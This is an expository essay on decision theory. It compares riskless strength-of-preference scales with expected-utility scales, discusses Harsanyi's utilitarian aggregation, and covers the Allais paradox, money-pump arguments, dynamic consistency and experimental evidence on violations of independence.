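*Strength of preference* is how much better one definite outcome is than another, judged without any gamble. For example, someone may feel that going from $0 to $10 is a bigger improvement than going from $100 to $110. *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference* (Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker, 2007) credits Alt and others with showing in the 1930s that judgments like these can fix a scale on which differences are meaningful. Most economists ignored such scales because they rest on introspection rather than observable choices.

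To construct one for Ada, we ask her which temperature divides the range from 10 to 20 °C into two equal improvements. She answers 15 °C. If we set her *riskless value* v to 0 at 10 °C and 1 at 20 °C, then v(15) is 0.5. Her halfway point is therefore 15 °C when she judges improvements, but about 13.6 °C, her certainty equivalent for the mixed forecast, when she chooses between forecasts. The zero and unit of both u and v are arbitrary, but changing them moves neither halfway point, so it can't remove this disagreement.

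Since u and v rank the temperatures in the same order, there is a rising function f such that

u(x) = f(v(x)).

For Ada, f(0) = 0, f(0.5) = 0.7 and f(1) = 1. Decision analysts use this formula to separate two reasons for caution. The shape of v describes how much each further degree is worth, and the bend in f describes the attitude to risk itself. *Relative Risk Aversion*, a 1982 article by Dyer and Sarin, criticises conventional measures of risk attitude for confounding the two and proposes measuring risk attitude relative to strength of preference. Bell and Raiffa called the risk aversion described by f *intrinsic risk aversion*.

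Suppose Finn and Gina have the same u as Ada, so that all three make the same choices between forecasts. Finn's v(15) is 0.7. His f is a straight line, so he is cautious only because the first five degrees are worth more to him than the next five. Gina's v(15) is 0.8. She too is risk averse in degrees, but she is risk seeking relative to value, because she would give up a guaranteed 15 °C, with a value of 0.8, for any chance of 20 °C greater than 70%. We could not tell the three apart by their choices between forecasts.

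If the functions are smooth, we can see how much each part contributes. Let A_u, A_v and A_f be the Arrow and Pratt measures for u, v and f. Differentiating f(v(x)) twice gives

A_u(x) = A_v(x) + v′(x) × A_f(v(x)).

On Ada's smooth curve, A_u was 0.17 per degree at every temperature. If her v rises in a straight line, by 0.1 per degree, then A_v is zero and A_f is about 1.7 at every value, so all of her risk aversion comes from f. For Finn, A_f is zero, so all of his risk aversion comes from v.

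### Whether the two scales must agree

Some philosophers and decision theorists think that Ada is making a mistake, because a rational agent's u and v have to agree. Their argument needs three premises:

1. There are facts about how much better one temperature is than another for Ada.
2. She can compare these differences without considering gambles.
3. When she compares two forecasts, nothing matters except how much better or worse the first is in each possible case, and how likely each case is.

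Suppose a fair coin decides the temperature. The steady forecast gives 15 °C either way. One version of the mixed forecast gives 10 °C on heads and 20 °C on tails, and a second version reverses these. Changing from the first version to the steady forecast makes the outcome one step better on heads and one step worse on tails, and so does changing from the steady forecast to the reversed version. Ada considers all these steps equal, so by the third premise the steady forecast must be better than the first version by exactly as much as the reversed version is better than the steady forecast. But the two mixed versions are equally good, because they offer the same chances of the same temperatures, so the steady forecast must be exactly as good as both of them. Ada should therefore be indifferent between the steady and mixed forecasts, and her u(15) should be 0.5.

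*Strength of Preference and Risky Choice* gives conditions of this kind under which u measures strength of preference. One is that the strength of a preference between two acts in one state of the world doesn't depend on what both acts would lead to in other states. This resembles the independence axiom, but it applies to the strength of a preference as well as its direction.

Luce and Raiffa, in their 1957 book, listed the belief that u represents strength of preference as a fallacy. The questions that determine u never ask the agent to compare one improvement with another. Daniel Ellsberg had argued in 1954 that the older economists' utility and von Neumann and Morgenstern's are different concepts with different tests, so nobody should assume that the two sets of numbers agree. William Baumol titled an article *The Cardinal Utility Which Is Ordinal* because the numbers are meant to rank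 gambles.

These objections are correct about the axioms, none of which mentions strength of preference. Ada can satisfy all four with u(15) = 0.7 and v(15) = 0.5. But the objections don't refute the argument for agreement, because it also relies on the third premise, which isn't among the axioms. Anyone who rejects the argument has to explain why a rational agent may be cautious about goodness itself.

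Expected utility theory allows any degree of caution about temperature or money, so it may seem arbitrary to forbid caution about goodness. The defender can reply that caution about temperature or money makes sense because an extra degree or dollar may do less good than the last one, which can't be true of an extra unit of goodness. This reply rules out one reason for Ada's caution, but she might have another, such as wanting to be safe from the worst outcome.

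John Broome also defends the link between u and goodness, but he doubts the second premise. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (Greaves, 2016) quotes a passage in which he questions whether we have "a clear intuitive concept of good that is quantitative in this sense". We know what it means for one outcome to be better than another, but "how much better" has no precise meaning until we weigh improvements against each other, as we do, for example, when outcomes are uncertain. If this weighing gives the amounts their meaning, u measures them correctly, because there is no independent scale that it could fail to match. But then we can no longer explain Ada's preference for the steady forecast by saying that 15 °C is nearly as good as 20 °C for her, because that would only restate the preference.

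Wakker wants a single scale for a more practical reason. He compares utility with mass, which became central to physics only when different ways of measuring it in different contexts all gave the same quantity. He argues that if u applied only to gambles, it would be little more than a tool for deriving some risky choices from others.

### Adding up people's utilities

The disagreement has consequences for ethics. According to utilitarianism, one situation is better than another if the people in it have more well-being in total. John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that expected utility theory supports this view. His Aggregation Theorem has three conditions. The first two are that the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for each person satisfies the axioms, and that the ranking by how good they are overall does too. The third is that a lottery at least as good as another for everyone is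 at least as good overall, and is better overall if it is also better for someone.

It follows that overall value is a weighted sum of the individual expected utilities, plus a constant. By the third condition, lotteries that are equally good for each person are equally good overall, so overall value depends only on the individual expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries averages each person's expected utility and the overall value in the same proportion, and this can hold for every mixture only if overall value is such a sum. Harsanyi's second argument, the Impartial Observer Theorem, derives a similar sum from the preferences someone would have if they had an equal chance of being each member of society.

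The economist Amartya Sen objected that a sum of utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense need not be a sum of well-being. Suppose Ada has a colleague with the same u and v, and they work in separate rooms. One heating plan keeps both rooms at 15 °C, and another keeps one at 10 °C and the other at 20 °C. With equal weights, the sum of u is 1.4 for the first plan and 1 for the second, while the sum of v is 1 for both. If v measures well-being, a utilitarian should be indifferent between the plans. Harsanyi's formula ranks the first plan higher because it adds up a concave function of well-being, which gives more weight to improvements for the worse off. Philosophers call this kind of view *prioritarianism*.

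Harsanyi and Sen could agree that the first plan is better. If the three conditions hold, the sum of u gives the correct ranking whatever we call the numbers. But if v is well-being, the theorem counts against utilitarianism, because the first plan is better even though both plans produce the same total well-being. Harsanyi never really answered this objection. He accused Sen of a "cumbersome camouflage operation", in which one maximises the sum of people's utilities but refuses to call them a measure of welfare.

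John Weymark, another economist, later stated Sen's criticism formally. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), he considers replies based on measurement theory. He accepts that a reply by Broome and Mathias Risse identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he doesn't think it is enough to rescue Harsanyi's interpretation.

Greaves calls the criticism "a semantic storm in a teacup". She suggests that before decision theory, "well-being" was indeterminate in the same way as "twice as big" is for cubes. If a cubic package has sides twice as long as another's, it needs a doorway twice as wide. If it has twice the volume, the doorway only has to be 26% wider. The ordinary meaning of "bigger" determines which of two cubes is bigger, but not which of these scales to use. On her view, Harsanyi was therefore entitled to make "well-being"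 more precise by choosing the scale given by u, just as physicists had to choose between two meanings of "mass" after Einstein.

This defence works only if no other scale has a better claim to the word. Greaves considers three that don't depend on gambles. The first counts the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, the second uses some quantity in the brain on which happiness depends, and the third divides a life into aspects such as health and housing and adds up their separate contributions. She points out that two states might be many levels of happiness apart even though the difference hardly matters, and that the aspects of a life are unlikely to contribute separately. A scale based on how good gambles are for someone at least reflects how important each change is. Her conclusion is tentative, partly because it depends on an unfinished theory of how words get their meanings.

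She accepts a different objection to Harsanyi. Because each person's u has its own arbitrary unit, the theorem can't show that everyone's well-being counts equally. At most, it supports a weighted sum with unknown weights. *VNM expected utility theory*, a forum post, suggests giving everyone's utilities the same average and variance before adding them up. This prevents anyone from dominating a group decision by stating huge numbers, but the post presents it as a way to share power, not welfare.

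A person's preferences may also concern other people. *Utility*, a chapter of lecture notes, gives the example of a mother who knowingly accepts hardship to benefit her children. The function u constructed from her choices measures what motivates her, and it can be high for an outcome that is bad for her. So even if u measured strength of preference perfectly, it might not measure well-being. Greaves avoids this problem by applying the axioms to how good lotteries are for each person, rather than to that person's preferences.

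### Measuring both scales in the same people

Whether people's u and v agree is an empirical question. Decision theorists began to measure both in the 1970s, and later work includes Krzysztofowicz's *Strength of preference and risk attitude in utility measurement* (1983). Most of them assumed expected utility, so they attributed any difference between the two scales to attitude to risk. *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference* (1997) reports a field study of farmers in which u was clearly not a linear function of v. An exponential function, which has the same A_f at every value, like Ada's smooth curve, fitted better. The farmers differed a lot from each other, but most were risk seeking relative to value, like Gina.

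Different ways of finding u from gambles gave different results for the same person, which was a problem for this approach. Abdellaoui and colleagues report that these differences could be as large as those between u and v. By 1989, some researchers, including Krzysztofowicz and Koch, had suggested giving up expected utility in such research. Wakker also questions whether v is observable at all.

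Abdellaoui and colleagues therefore compared the scales under *prospect theory*, a descriptive theory in which people give probabilities weights that may differ from the probabilities themselves. They interviewed 50 economics students in France and excluded three who gave erratic answers. To find u, they looked for a sum t₁ such that the student was indifferent between two gambles. One gave a 1/3 chance of t₁ and otherwise 1,000 francs, and the other gave a 1/3 chance of 5,000 francs (about $850) and otherwise 2,000. If π is the weight the student gives to a 1/3 chance, this indifference implies that

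u(t₁) − u(5,000) = ((1 − π)/π) × (u(2,000) − u(1,000)).

They then replaced 5,000 with t₁ to find t₂, and repeated this until they reached t₆. The right-hand side stays the same, so each step adds the same utility, whatever the value of π.

To find v, they asked, without using a gamble, what sum would improve on t₁ as much as t₁ improved on 5,000 francs, and continued in the same way. The table shows the average answers. The first step is the same by design.

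| Equal steps above 5,000 francs | From gambles | From strength of preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,048 | 8,048 |
| 2 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 6 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but this does not show that the scales are equal. The judgments of strength gave higher sums at every step after the first, by about 12% at the last step, and individual answers varied so much that a study of this size could easily miss a moderate difference.

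The students might also have used the same rule of thumb for both kinds of question. To check this, the researchers asked 34 of them for certainty equivalents. With a 1/3 chance of t₆ and otherwise 5,000 francs, the answers fitted the scale from the first gambles. With a 2/3 chance of t₆, the average answer was 13,329 francs. Under expected utility this sum should have a utility of 2/3, but on that scale about 18,000 francs has that utility. Earlier studies had found that people typically give a chance of 1/3 its full weight but treat a chance of 2/3 as if it were about 51%. After the researchers corrected for this, all the methods gave similar scales.

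The same correction could explain Ada's answers. She may have a single scale on which 15 °C is at 0.5, and treat a 70% chance of 20 °C as if it were 50%. We can't tell from her indifference at 70% alone whether she is doing this or has a bent f. But if an agent satisfies the axioms, we will find the same u whichever gambles we use, even if f is bent. The students' answers to the 1/3 and 2/3 gambles implied different utilities, so no choice of f can explain them.

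This evidence is limited because the researchers took the probability weights from earlier studies and applied them to every student. The sums were also large, the choices were hypothetical, and analyses of individual students gave no significant results. Stalmeier and Bezembinder had found similar agreement in 1999 for time spent with migraine, also after correcting for probability weights. The results for the farmers are harder to reconcile with a single scale. People who give too little weight to large probabilities look more risk averse than their strength of preference would imply, but most of the farmers looked less risk averse than theirs implied.

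## The case for and against valuing a forecast by the average utility of its outcomes

Someone who treats a two-thirds chance as if it were about one half, as the French students apparently did, is not averaging utilities with the probabilities as weights. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a quick argument for averaging, which is that a good decision rule should consider every possible outcome and weight each in proportion to its probability. But anyone who doubts averaging will also doubt that the weights must be proportional. Defenders of averaging therefore usually argue for the independence axiom, which implies averaging when combined with the other three axioms.

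### What independence adds

Independence makes the forecast value U linear in the probabilities, so each temperature contributes its probability times its utility, whatever the other possible temperatures are. For Ada, moving one percentage point of probability from 10 °C to 15 °C adds 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007 to U, whether the chance of 10 °C falls from 51% to 50% or from 1% to zero. But to someone who judges forecasts by their coldest possible temperature, only removing the last percentage point of 10 °C matters, and it matters a great deal.

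In 1952 Paul Samuelson defended the independence axiom on the ground that outcomes that never occur together can't affect each other's value. Milk may be worth more to someone who has coffee to put it in, but tomorrow's temperature can't be both 10 °C and 20 °C.

### Allais's problem

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in which many people's preferences don't match average utility under any utility function. To restate his problem in temperatures, suppose a draw from 100 numbered tickets determines tomorrow's temperature.

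| Forecast | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 15 °C | 15 °C | 15 °C |
| 1B | 10 °C | 20 °C | 15 °C |
| 2A | 15 °C | 15 °C | 10 °C |
| 2B | 10 °C | 20 °C | 10 °C |

The first choice is between 1A, which is 15 °C for certain, and 1B, which has a 10% chance of 20 °C, an 89% chance of 15 °C and a 1% chance of 10 °C. The second choice is between 2A, with an 11% chance of 15 °C and an 89% chance of 10 °C, and 2B, with a 10% chance of 20 °C and a 90% chance of 10 °C.

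Hugo chooses 1A and 2B. He doesn't want to risk a cold day when he could have 15 °C for certain. In the second choice a cold day is likely anyway, so he accepts one more percentage point of risk for the chance of a warmer day. If we set u(10) = 0 and u(20) = 1, 1A has a higher expected utility than 1B only if

u(15) > 0.10 + 0.89u(15), which means that 0.11u(15) > 0.10.

But 2B has a higher expected utility than 2A only if 0.10 > 0.11u(15). No value of u(15) meets both conditions, so no outcome utility represents Hugo's preferences. For Ada, 0.11u(15) is 0.077, and for Ben it is 0.033. Both are below 0.10, so Ada and Ben choose 1B and 2B. Someone whose u(15) is above 10/11, or about 0.91, chooses 1A and 2A.

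Changing from 1A to 1B moves eleven percentage points of probability from 15 °C, ten of them to 20 °C and one to 10 °C. Changing from 2A to 2B does the same. If U is linear, both changes alter U by 0.10 − 0.11u(15), so either both are improvements or neither is.

Hugo's preferences for 1A over 1B and for 2B over 2A violate independence. On tickets 1 to 11, both 1A and 2A give 15 °C, while both 1B and 2B give the *eleven-ticket gamble*, a 10/11 chance of 20 °C and otherwise 10 °C. The remaining 89 tickets give 15 °C in the first choice and 10 °C in the second, whichever option he picks. So in each choice, option A mixes 15 °C for certain with a third forecast, and option B mixes the eleven-ticket gamble with that same forecast in the same proportions. By independence, Hugo may prefer 1A to 1B only if he prefers 15 °C for certain to the eleven-ticket gamble, and 2B to 2A only if he prefers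 the gamble.

A related pattern is the *common ratio effect*. Someone might prefer 15 °C for certain to an 80% chance of 20 °C, but prefer a 20% chance of 20 °C to a 25% chance of 15 °C, with 10 °C otherwise. The second choice divides both chances of a warmer day by four. If u(10) = 0 and u(20) = 1, the expected utilities are u(15) and 0.8 in the first choice and a quarter of each in the second, so the preference should stay the same.

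### Deciding branch by branch

Leonard Savage, a statistician who extended expected utility theory to cases without given probabilities, at first made the same choices as Hugo. He then laid out the options by ticket, as in the table, and changed his mind about the second choice. In his 1954 book, he wrote that he had "corrected an error" (quoted in Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022, *When Choices Are Mistakes*).

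If the ticket is above 11, Hugo's choice makes no difference in either problem. If it is 11 or below, he is choosing in both problems between 15 °C for certain and the eleven-ticket gamble. By Savage's reasoning, Hugo should decide which of these he prefers and choose accordingly in both problems.

Allais's problem gives probabilities and doesn't mention tickets, so this argument assumes that only the final chances matter to Hugo. Someone who cared about the stages of a gamble could follow Savage's reasoning whenever they could see separate branches, and still choose 1A and 2B from a plain list of probabilities. The "no fun gambling" condition rules this out. Without it, the argument supports only a rule about gambles in stages, which economists call *compound independence*.

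The more controversial assumption is that Hugo can judge each branch separately. He likes 1A because it guarantees 15 °C, and that guarantee depends on the whole row of the table, not on any single column. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational agent may give extra weight to the worse cases, beyond how good and how likely each outcome is. On this view, tickets 12 to 100 matter even when they are the same for both options. In the first problem they also give 15 °C, so 15 °C on the low tickets completes a guarantee, while in the second it only adds to a small chance of a warmer day.

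Savage's defenders can ask why the guarantee matters. If Hugo draws ticket 5, the fact that ticket 50 would also have given 15 °C doesn't make the day any warmer. Hugo can reply that he has to choose before the draw, when any of the hundred tickets might be his, so he is choosing between whole forecasts. He might instead say that 10 °C would feel worse if he had given up a certain 15 °C, but that would make it a different outcome. I find neither argument decisive, because the assumption that we can judge branches separately is very close to the axiom it is meant to support.

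### A money pump against Hugo

Another argument is that people who violate independence will pay for something they could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) constructs several such cases, in which the agents know in advance exactly what offers they will get.

Suppose Hugo prefers 15 °C for certain to the eleven-ticket gamble, which fits his liking for guarantees. He currently holds 2B. He will first learn whether his ticket is above 11, in which case it will be 10 °C. If it isn't, he will hold the eleven-ticket gamble until he learns the exact number. An exploiter makes him two offers:

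1. Before the draw, Hugo can pay one cent to keep 2B and receive no further offers.
2. If he declines and the ticket turns out to be 11 or below, he can swap the eleven-ticket gamble for 15 °C at no cost.

Hugo can predict that he would accept the swap, so he knows that declining the first offer would lead to 15 °C on the low tickets and 10 °C on the others, which is 2A. He prefers 2B to 2A, and we can assume the difference is worth at least one cent to him, or else choose a smaller fee. So he pays. But if he had declined both offers, he would still have had 2B and been a cent better off whatever the ticket.

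If Hugo instead prefers the eleven-ticket gamble to 15 °C, the exploiter can use his preference for 1A over 1B against him. Hugo now starts with 1A. He knows that after drawing a low ticket he would swap 15 °C for the gamble, which would turn 1A into 1B, so he pays a cent to prevent the swap.

Gustafsson also has a version that works however Hugo ranks these two possibilities. A fair coin gives Hugo 2A if it lands heads and 1B if it lands tails. After the toss, he can pay two cents to swap 2A for 2B, or 1B for 1A, and he would accept either swap. His overall chances are 45% for 10 °C, 50% for 15 °C and 5% for 20 °C with or without the swaps, because the two swaps move probability in opposite directions. Trading would only lose him two cents, so he would pay one cent before the toss to avoid it.

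None of this can happen to Ada. If she gets X on the low tickets and r on the others, she values the whole forecast at 0.11U(X) + 0.89U(r). The second term is the same whatever X is, so she ranks the possibilities for X the same way before and after she learns she has a low ticket. Decision theorists call this agreement between earlier plans and later choices *dynamic consistency*.

Some violations of independence remove a preference rather than reverse it. The person who looks only at the coldest temperature prefers the steady forecast to the mixed one, but becomes indifferent if a coin toss may replace either forecast with a certain 10 °C. Gustafsson turns this kind of case into a reversal by making the preferred option slightly worse. Suppose the person would still prefer the steady forecast if it cost a cent. If the fee also makes the coin toss involving the steady forecast worse, they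 now prefer the toss involving the mixed forecast, and an exploiter can use that reversal.

This extra step assumes that a fee makes a forecast worse even if the agent will only have to pay it in some cases. An agent that judges forecasts only by their worst outcome would deny this, because the worst outcome is still a day at 10 °C without a fee. Such an agent can reject the argument, but only by being indifferent to a pointless fee.

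One could object that Hugo's first payment is sensible, since it protects him from a later choice he doesn't want to make. Gustafsson agrees that the payment is rational given Hugo's preferences, but he criticises the preferences themselves, because they alone prevent Hugo from declining both offers.

### Risks that have already passed

The argument assumes that once Hugo knows he has a low ticket, he will consider only what can still happen. Gustafsson calls this assumption *decision-tree separability*, and economists often call it *consequentialism* (not the ethical theory of that name).

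Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects consequentialism. According to *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990), which finds his argument compelling, he regards consequentialism as a version, applied over time, of the separability that people like Hugo deny. If Hugo cares about how a forecast's outcomes fit together, he need not stop caring once some of them have failed to occur.

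On Machina's alternative, which *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* summarises, an agent's later preferences take account of the risks that the agent has already borne. After drawing a low ticket, Hugo still counts the 89% chance of 10 °C that he has just escaped. He ranks each remaining possibility X by

U(0.11X + 0.89r),

where r is what the other tickets would have given him, in this case 10 °C for certain. He therefore compares 15 °C and the eleven-ticket gamble as parts of 2A and 2B. Because he prefers 2B, he declines the swap, and he has no reason to pay anyone to prevent it. His plans and his choices now agree even though he violates independence.

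A drawback of this solution is that Hugo's choice between 15 °C and the eleven-ticket gamble depends on what would have happened if he had drawn a different ticket. If the 89 high tickets would have given 15 °C, he takes the certain 15 °C, and if they would have given 10 °C, he takes the gamble. Yet in both cases he has a low ticket and faces the same possibilities.

Gustafsson considers and rejects six ways in which agents might avoid exploitation by sticking to a plan. If Hugo declines the swap although he prefers 15 °C all things considered, he acts against his own preference, which Gustafsson thinks is irrational. Hugo might instead change his preferences when he makes the plan, or make himself unable to depart from it. Either would be an option that the original problem didn't include, and the exploiter could make it too expensive. If Hugo has to replace his preferences to escape exploitation,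 that also suggests something was wrong with them.

Hugo might have a higher-order preference for being steadfast, but Gustafsson replies that his overall preferences should already include it. Following plans only when one doesn't prefer to deviate doesn't help either, because Hugo does prefer to deviate here.

The remaining approach is the closest to Machina's. Hugo might prefer the gamble after drawing a low ticket because he cares about how he reached that point, including what he planned. Gustafsson compares caring about a missed opportunity to caring about a *sunk cost*, which can't be recovered. Once Hugo knows the ticket is low, his reasons for the plan no longer apply.

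Gustafsson acknowledges that this reply restricts what a rational agent may care about, and so goes beyond a purely formal theory of preference. It also doesn't quite fit Machina's agent, who need not value plans for their own sake. That agent has a single ranking of whole forecasts and keeps applying it after some possibilities have been ruled out. One can still object that risks the agent has escaped are irrelevant, but Savage's defenders made the same objection to Hugo's guarantee. The money pump therefore makes the cost of disagreement more vivid, but I doubt it gives a new reason to someone who thinks such risks matter.

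Hill (2013) may offer another way to reconcile plans with later choices. In *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, he considers agents who don't know the probabilities, and argues that dynamic consistency should apply to the contingencies the agents themselves foresee and plan for, not to those a theorist selects. On this definition, an agent can be dynamically consistent and accept consequentialism without maximising expected utility.

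### How common Allais's pattern is

Allais used his problem to challenge the view that rational people maximise expected utility, but from the late 1970s decision theorists treated it mainly as evidence about how people actually choose. The original prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs. Few researchers could pay that much, and results with other prizes have varied.

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reviewed 81 experiments from 29 studies. Their later survey, *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, covers 143 experimental designs from 39 articles. The table shows how often each survey found the expected pattern, no clear effect, or the reverse pattern. In Allais's problem, the reverse pattern is choosing 1B and 2A.

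| Type of problem | Designs | Expected pattern | No effect | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allais's problem | 81 | 46.9% | 33.3% | 19.8% |
| Common ratio | 143 | 59.4% | 30.1% | 10.5% |

Blavatskyy and colleagues call the Allais paradox a fragile finding. It is more likely to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, and when the middle prize is close to the highest. It is also more likely when participants see a plain list of probabilities than when they see a gamble in stages. Seeing the stages may encourage people to reason branch by branch, which would explain the difference. But people might also regard the two presentations as different gambles, in which case we could not infer from their answers whether they accept independence for plain lists.

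### Whether noise explains the common ratio effect

People sometimes choose differently when they face the same choice twice, so part of the evidence against expected utility may reflect errors rather than preferences. Suppose everyone in an experiment maximises expected utility and has u(15) = 0.9. In the first common ratio choice, 15 °C for certain is better than an 80% chance of 20 °C by 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. In the second choice, where the chances are a quarter as large, the difference is only 0.025, so a smaller error can reverse the choice.

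If the errors in comparing two options are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, 84% of people will choose 15 °C in the first problem but only 60% in the second. A quarter of them seem to have violated independence, although all their preferences satisfy it. If everyone had Ada's u(15) of 0.7, the same errors would produce the reverse pattern, with 16% choosing 15 °C in the first problem and 40% in the second.

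McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid this problem by asking for valuations. Participants first state what certain sum would be as good as, say, an 80% chance of a larger prize. They then state what sum, with a 25% chance of getting it, would be as good as a 20% chance of that prize. The two sums are the same for someone who maximises expected utility. The researchers found no systematic preference in line with the common ratio effect among 900 online participants. They also gave them paired choices and showed that noise could produce the effect even in people without such a preference.

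Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, object that noise can bias valuations too. When u is curved, equal errors in utility correspond to different amounts of money, so they don't cancel out in the average valuation. They also point out that the bias in paired choices depends on the source of the errors. Comparing the two percentages is a fair test if errors affect the utility of each prize, rather than the value of each gamble separately.

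They recommend a stricter test that works under both assumptions. A common ratio effect counts only if most people choose the certain option in the first problem and the riskier option in the second. The change from 84% to 60% in the example above would not count. A well-known 1979 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky passes the test, because 80% of participants took the certain sum in the first problem and 65% took the riskier option in the second. Of the 143 designs in the survey, 41% show the effect by this standard and 7% show the reverse. In the experiments by McGranaghan and colleagues, each pattern appears in 10% of cases.

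Even the stricter test can't rule out every kind of noise. Suppose two thirds of people prefer the less risky option in both problems and the rest prefer the riskier one. In the first problem, where the less risky option is certain, nobody makes a mistake, so two thirds choose it. In the second, those who prefer the less risky option choose it only half the time, while the others make no mistakes. Only one third then choose the less risky option, so the majority reverses even though everyone's preferences satisfy independence.

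Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that allowing errors this lopsided makes real violations almost impossible to detect. They simulated 10,000 experiments in which people's preferences followed prospect theory, with errors added. Their own test correctly rejected expected utility in 9,727 experiments, while a test that allowed for lopsided errors did so in 3.

The choice of prizes and probabilities also matters. Echenique and Tserenjigmid also calculated how an agent who follows prospect theory would choose across 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. The agent reversed its preference in only 383 of them, and in all of those the certain sum was within 20% of the risky option's average. Experiments with arbitrary combinations will therefore often miss the effect, while earlier studies mostly used combinations that were likely to produce it. After the dispute over noise, there is still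 good evidence that majorities reverse in some problems, but much weaker evidence that people violate independence in a typical choice.

In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) studied both the common ratio pattern and the kind of problem that Allais posed, over a wide range of prizes and probabilities. They found regularities that fit neither expected utility nor its leading alternatives, and proposed a new model based on "upside potential".

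### Whether people regard their violations as mistakes

Savage changed his choice when he saw that it conflicted with a principle he accepted. If most people would do the same, their violations of independence would be weak evidence that they reject it. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested this with 110 participants, mainly students at Ohio State University.

The researchers first offered participants simple rules corresponding to six axioms. A participant who selected a rule let it make some choices on their behalf, and one of these choices could determine their payment. Participants then chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. If their choices conflicted with a rule they had selected, they saw the conflict and could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. To check whether participants would select any rule they were offered, the researchers also offered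 the opposite of each rule.

Of the participants, 83% selected independence and 14% selected its opposite, but 75% of those who selected independence went on to violate it at least once. The table shows what participants did about conflicts between their choices and four of the rules. *Branch independence*, which is at stake in Allais's problem, is the principle that a preference between two options must not change when a part common to both changes. The percentages leave out a few other responses, such as changing both the rule and the choices.

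| Rule selected | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped rule | Left conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Opposite of independence | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |

When participants resolved a conflict with independence, they usually did so in favour of the axiom. This gives Savage some support, and the results for branch independence give him more, although they involve only 22 conflicts. But participants left almost half of the conflicts with independence unresolved, far more than for transitivity. They may have found mixtures of lotteries hard to understand, or become tired, since unresolved conflicts were somewhat more common towards the end.

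The results for the opposite rule are also a reason for caution. People who had selected it changed their choices to fit it in 24% of conflicts, not much below the 34% for independence, so some participants may have followed whatever rule they had picked without much thought about its merits. In a shorter online experiment on independence, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people with lower scores on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to bring their choices into line with the axiom. If revisions came mainly from careful thought, one would expect people with higher scores to do this more often.

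People can also endorse a rule in the abstract without accepting what it implies for a particular choice. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts Nielsen and Rehbeck's method with a more direct one advocated by Humphrey and Kruse. In a classic 1974 experiment of the more direct kind, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people Allais's problem, presented them with arguments about the independence axiom, and let them choose again. Most of those who had violated the axiom kept their original choices.

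## Ways of valuing a forecast that are not averages

If Hugo hears every argument for independence and still chooses 1A and 2B, he can reject that axiom and keep the other three. Some forecast value U then still ranks all forecasts as he does, but no outcome utility u has averages that give the same ranking.

### Values without averages

*Equilibrium without Independence* (Crawford, 1990) explains why U exists by comparing forecasts to baskets of goods. If a shopper's ranking of baskets of bread, milk and wine is complete, transitive and continuous, then by Debreu's theorem a continuous function of the three quantities represents it. A forecast is also a list of three quantities, the probabilities of 10, 15 and 20 °C, so the same theorem applies. Debreu's continuity condition is that small enough changes never reverse a strict preference. This is stronger than the continuity axiom, which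 only concerns mixtures of two forecasts.

Such a U need not be linear in the probabilities. Non-linearity alone doesn't rule out an average, since cubing Ada's forecast values also makes them non-linear without changing her preferences. A better test is to draw lines through equally good forecasts in the triangle. Ada's lines are straight and parallel. Without independence, the lines can curve or fan out, and then no u has averages that reproduce the ranking.

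Dropping independence allows a huge range of functions, some of them absurd. Someone who likes warmth would probably want U to respect *dominance*. One forecast dominates another if its chance of at least t degrees is no lower for every t and higher for some t. Expected utility respects dominance whenever u rises with temperature, because moving probability from colder to warmer outcomes raises the average of u.

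### The average minus the spread

The simplest way to express a dislike of uncertainty is to subtract it. Markowitz's portfolio theory of 1952, which De Giorgi and Mahmoud describe as the first mathematical foundation for diversifying investments, has investors seek a high average return and a low variance. A similar rule for temperatures is

U = m − s,

where m is the average and s is the standard deviation. The steady forecast scores 15 and the mixed forecast scores 15 − 5 = 10.

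A forecast of 10 °C for certain scores 10. A forecast with a 90% chance of 10 °C and a 10% chance of 20 °C has an average of 11 °C and a variance of 0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 9² = 9, so its standard deviation is 3 and its score is 11 − 3 = 8. The rule ranks the second forecast lower, even though it never gives a colder day than the first and sometimes gives a warmer one.

This isn't a quirk of the 10% chance. With a chance p of 20 °C and otherwise 10 °C, the score is

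U = 10 + 10p − 10√(p(1 − p)),

which is below 10 for every p between 0 and 0.5. Giving the standard deviation less weight makes the problem smaller but doesn't remove it. If we subtract only a tenth of s, the rule still penalises any chance of 20 °C below about 1%. When p is tiny, the average grows in proportion to p but the standard deviation grows in proportion to its square root, which is much larger.

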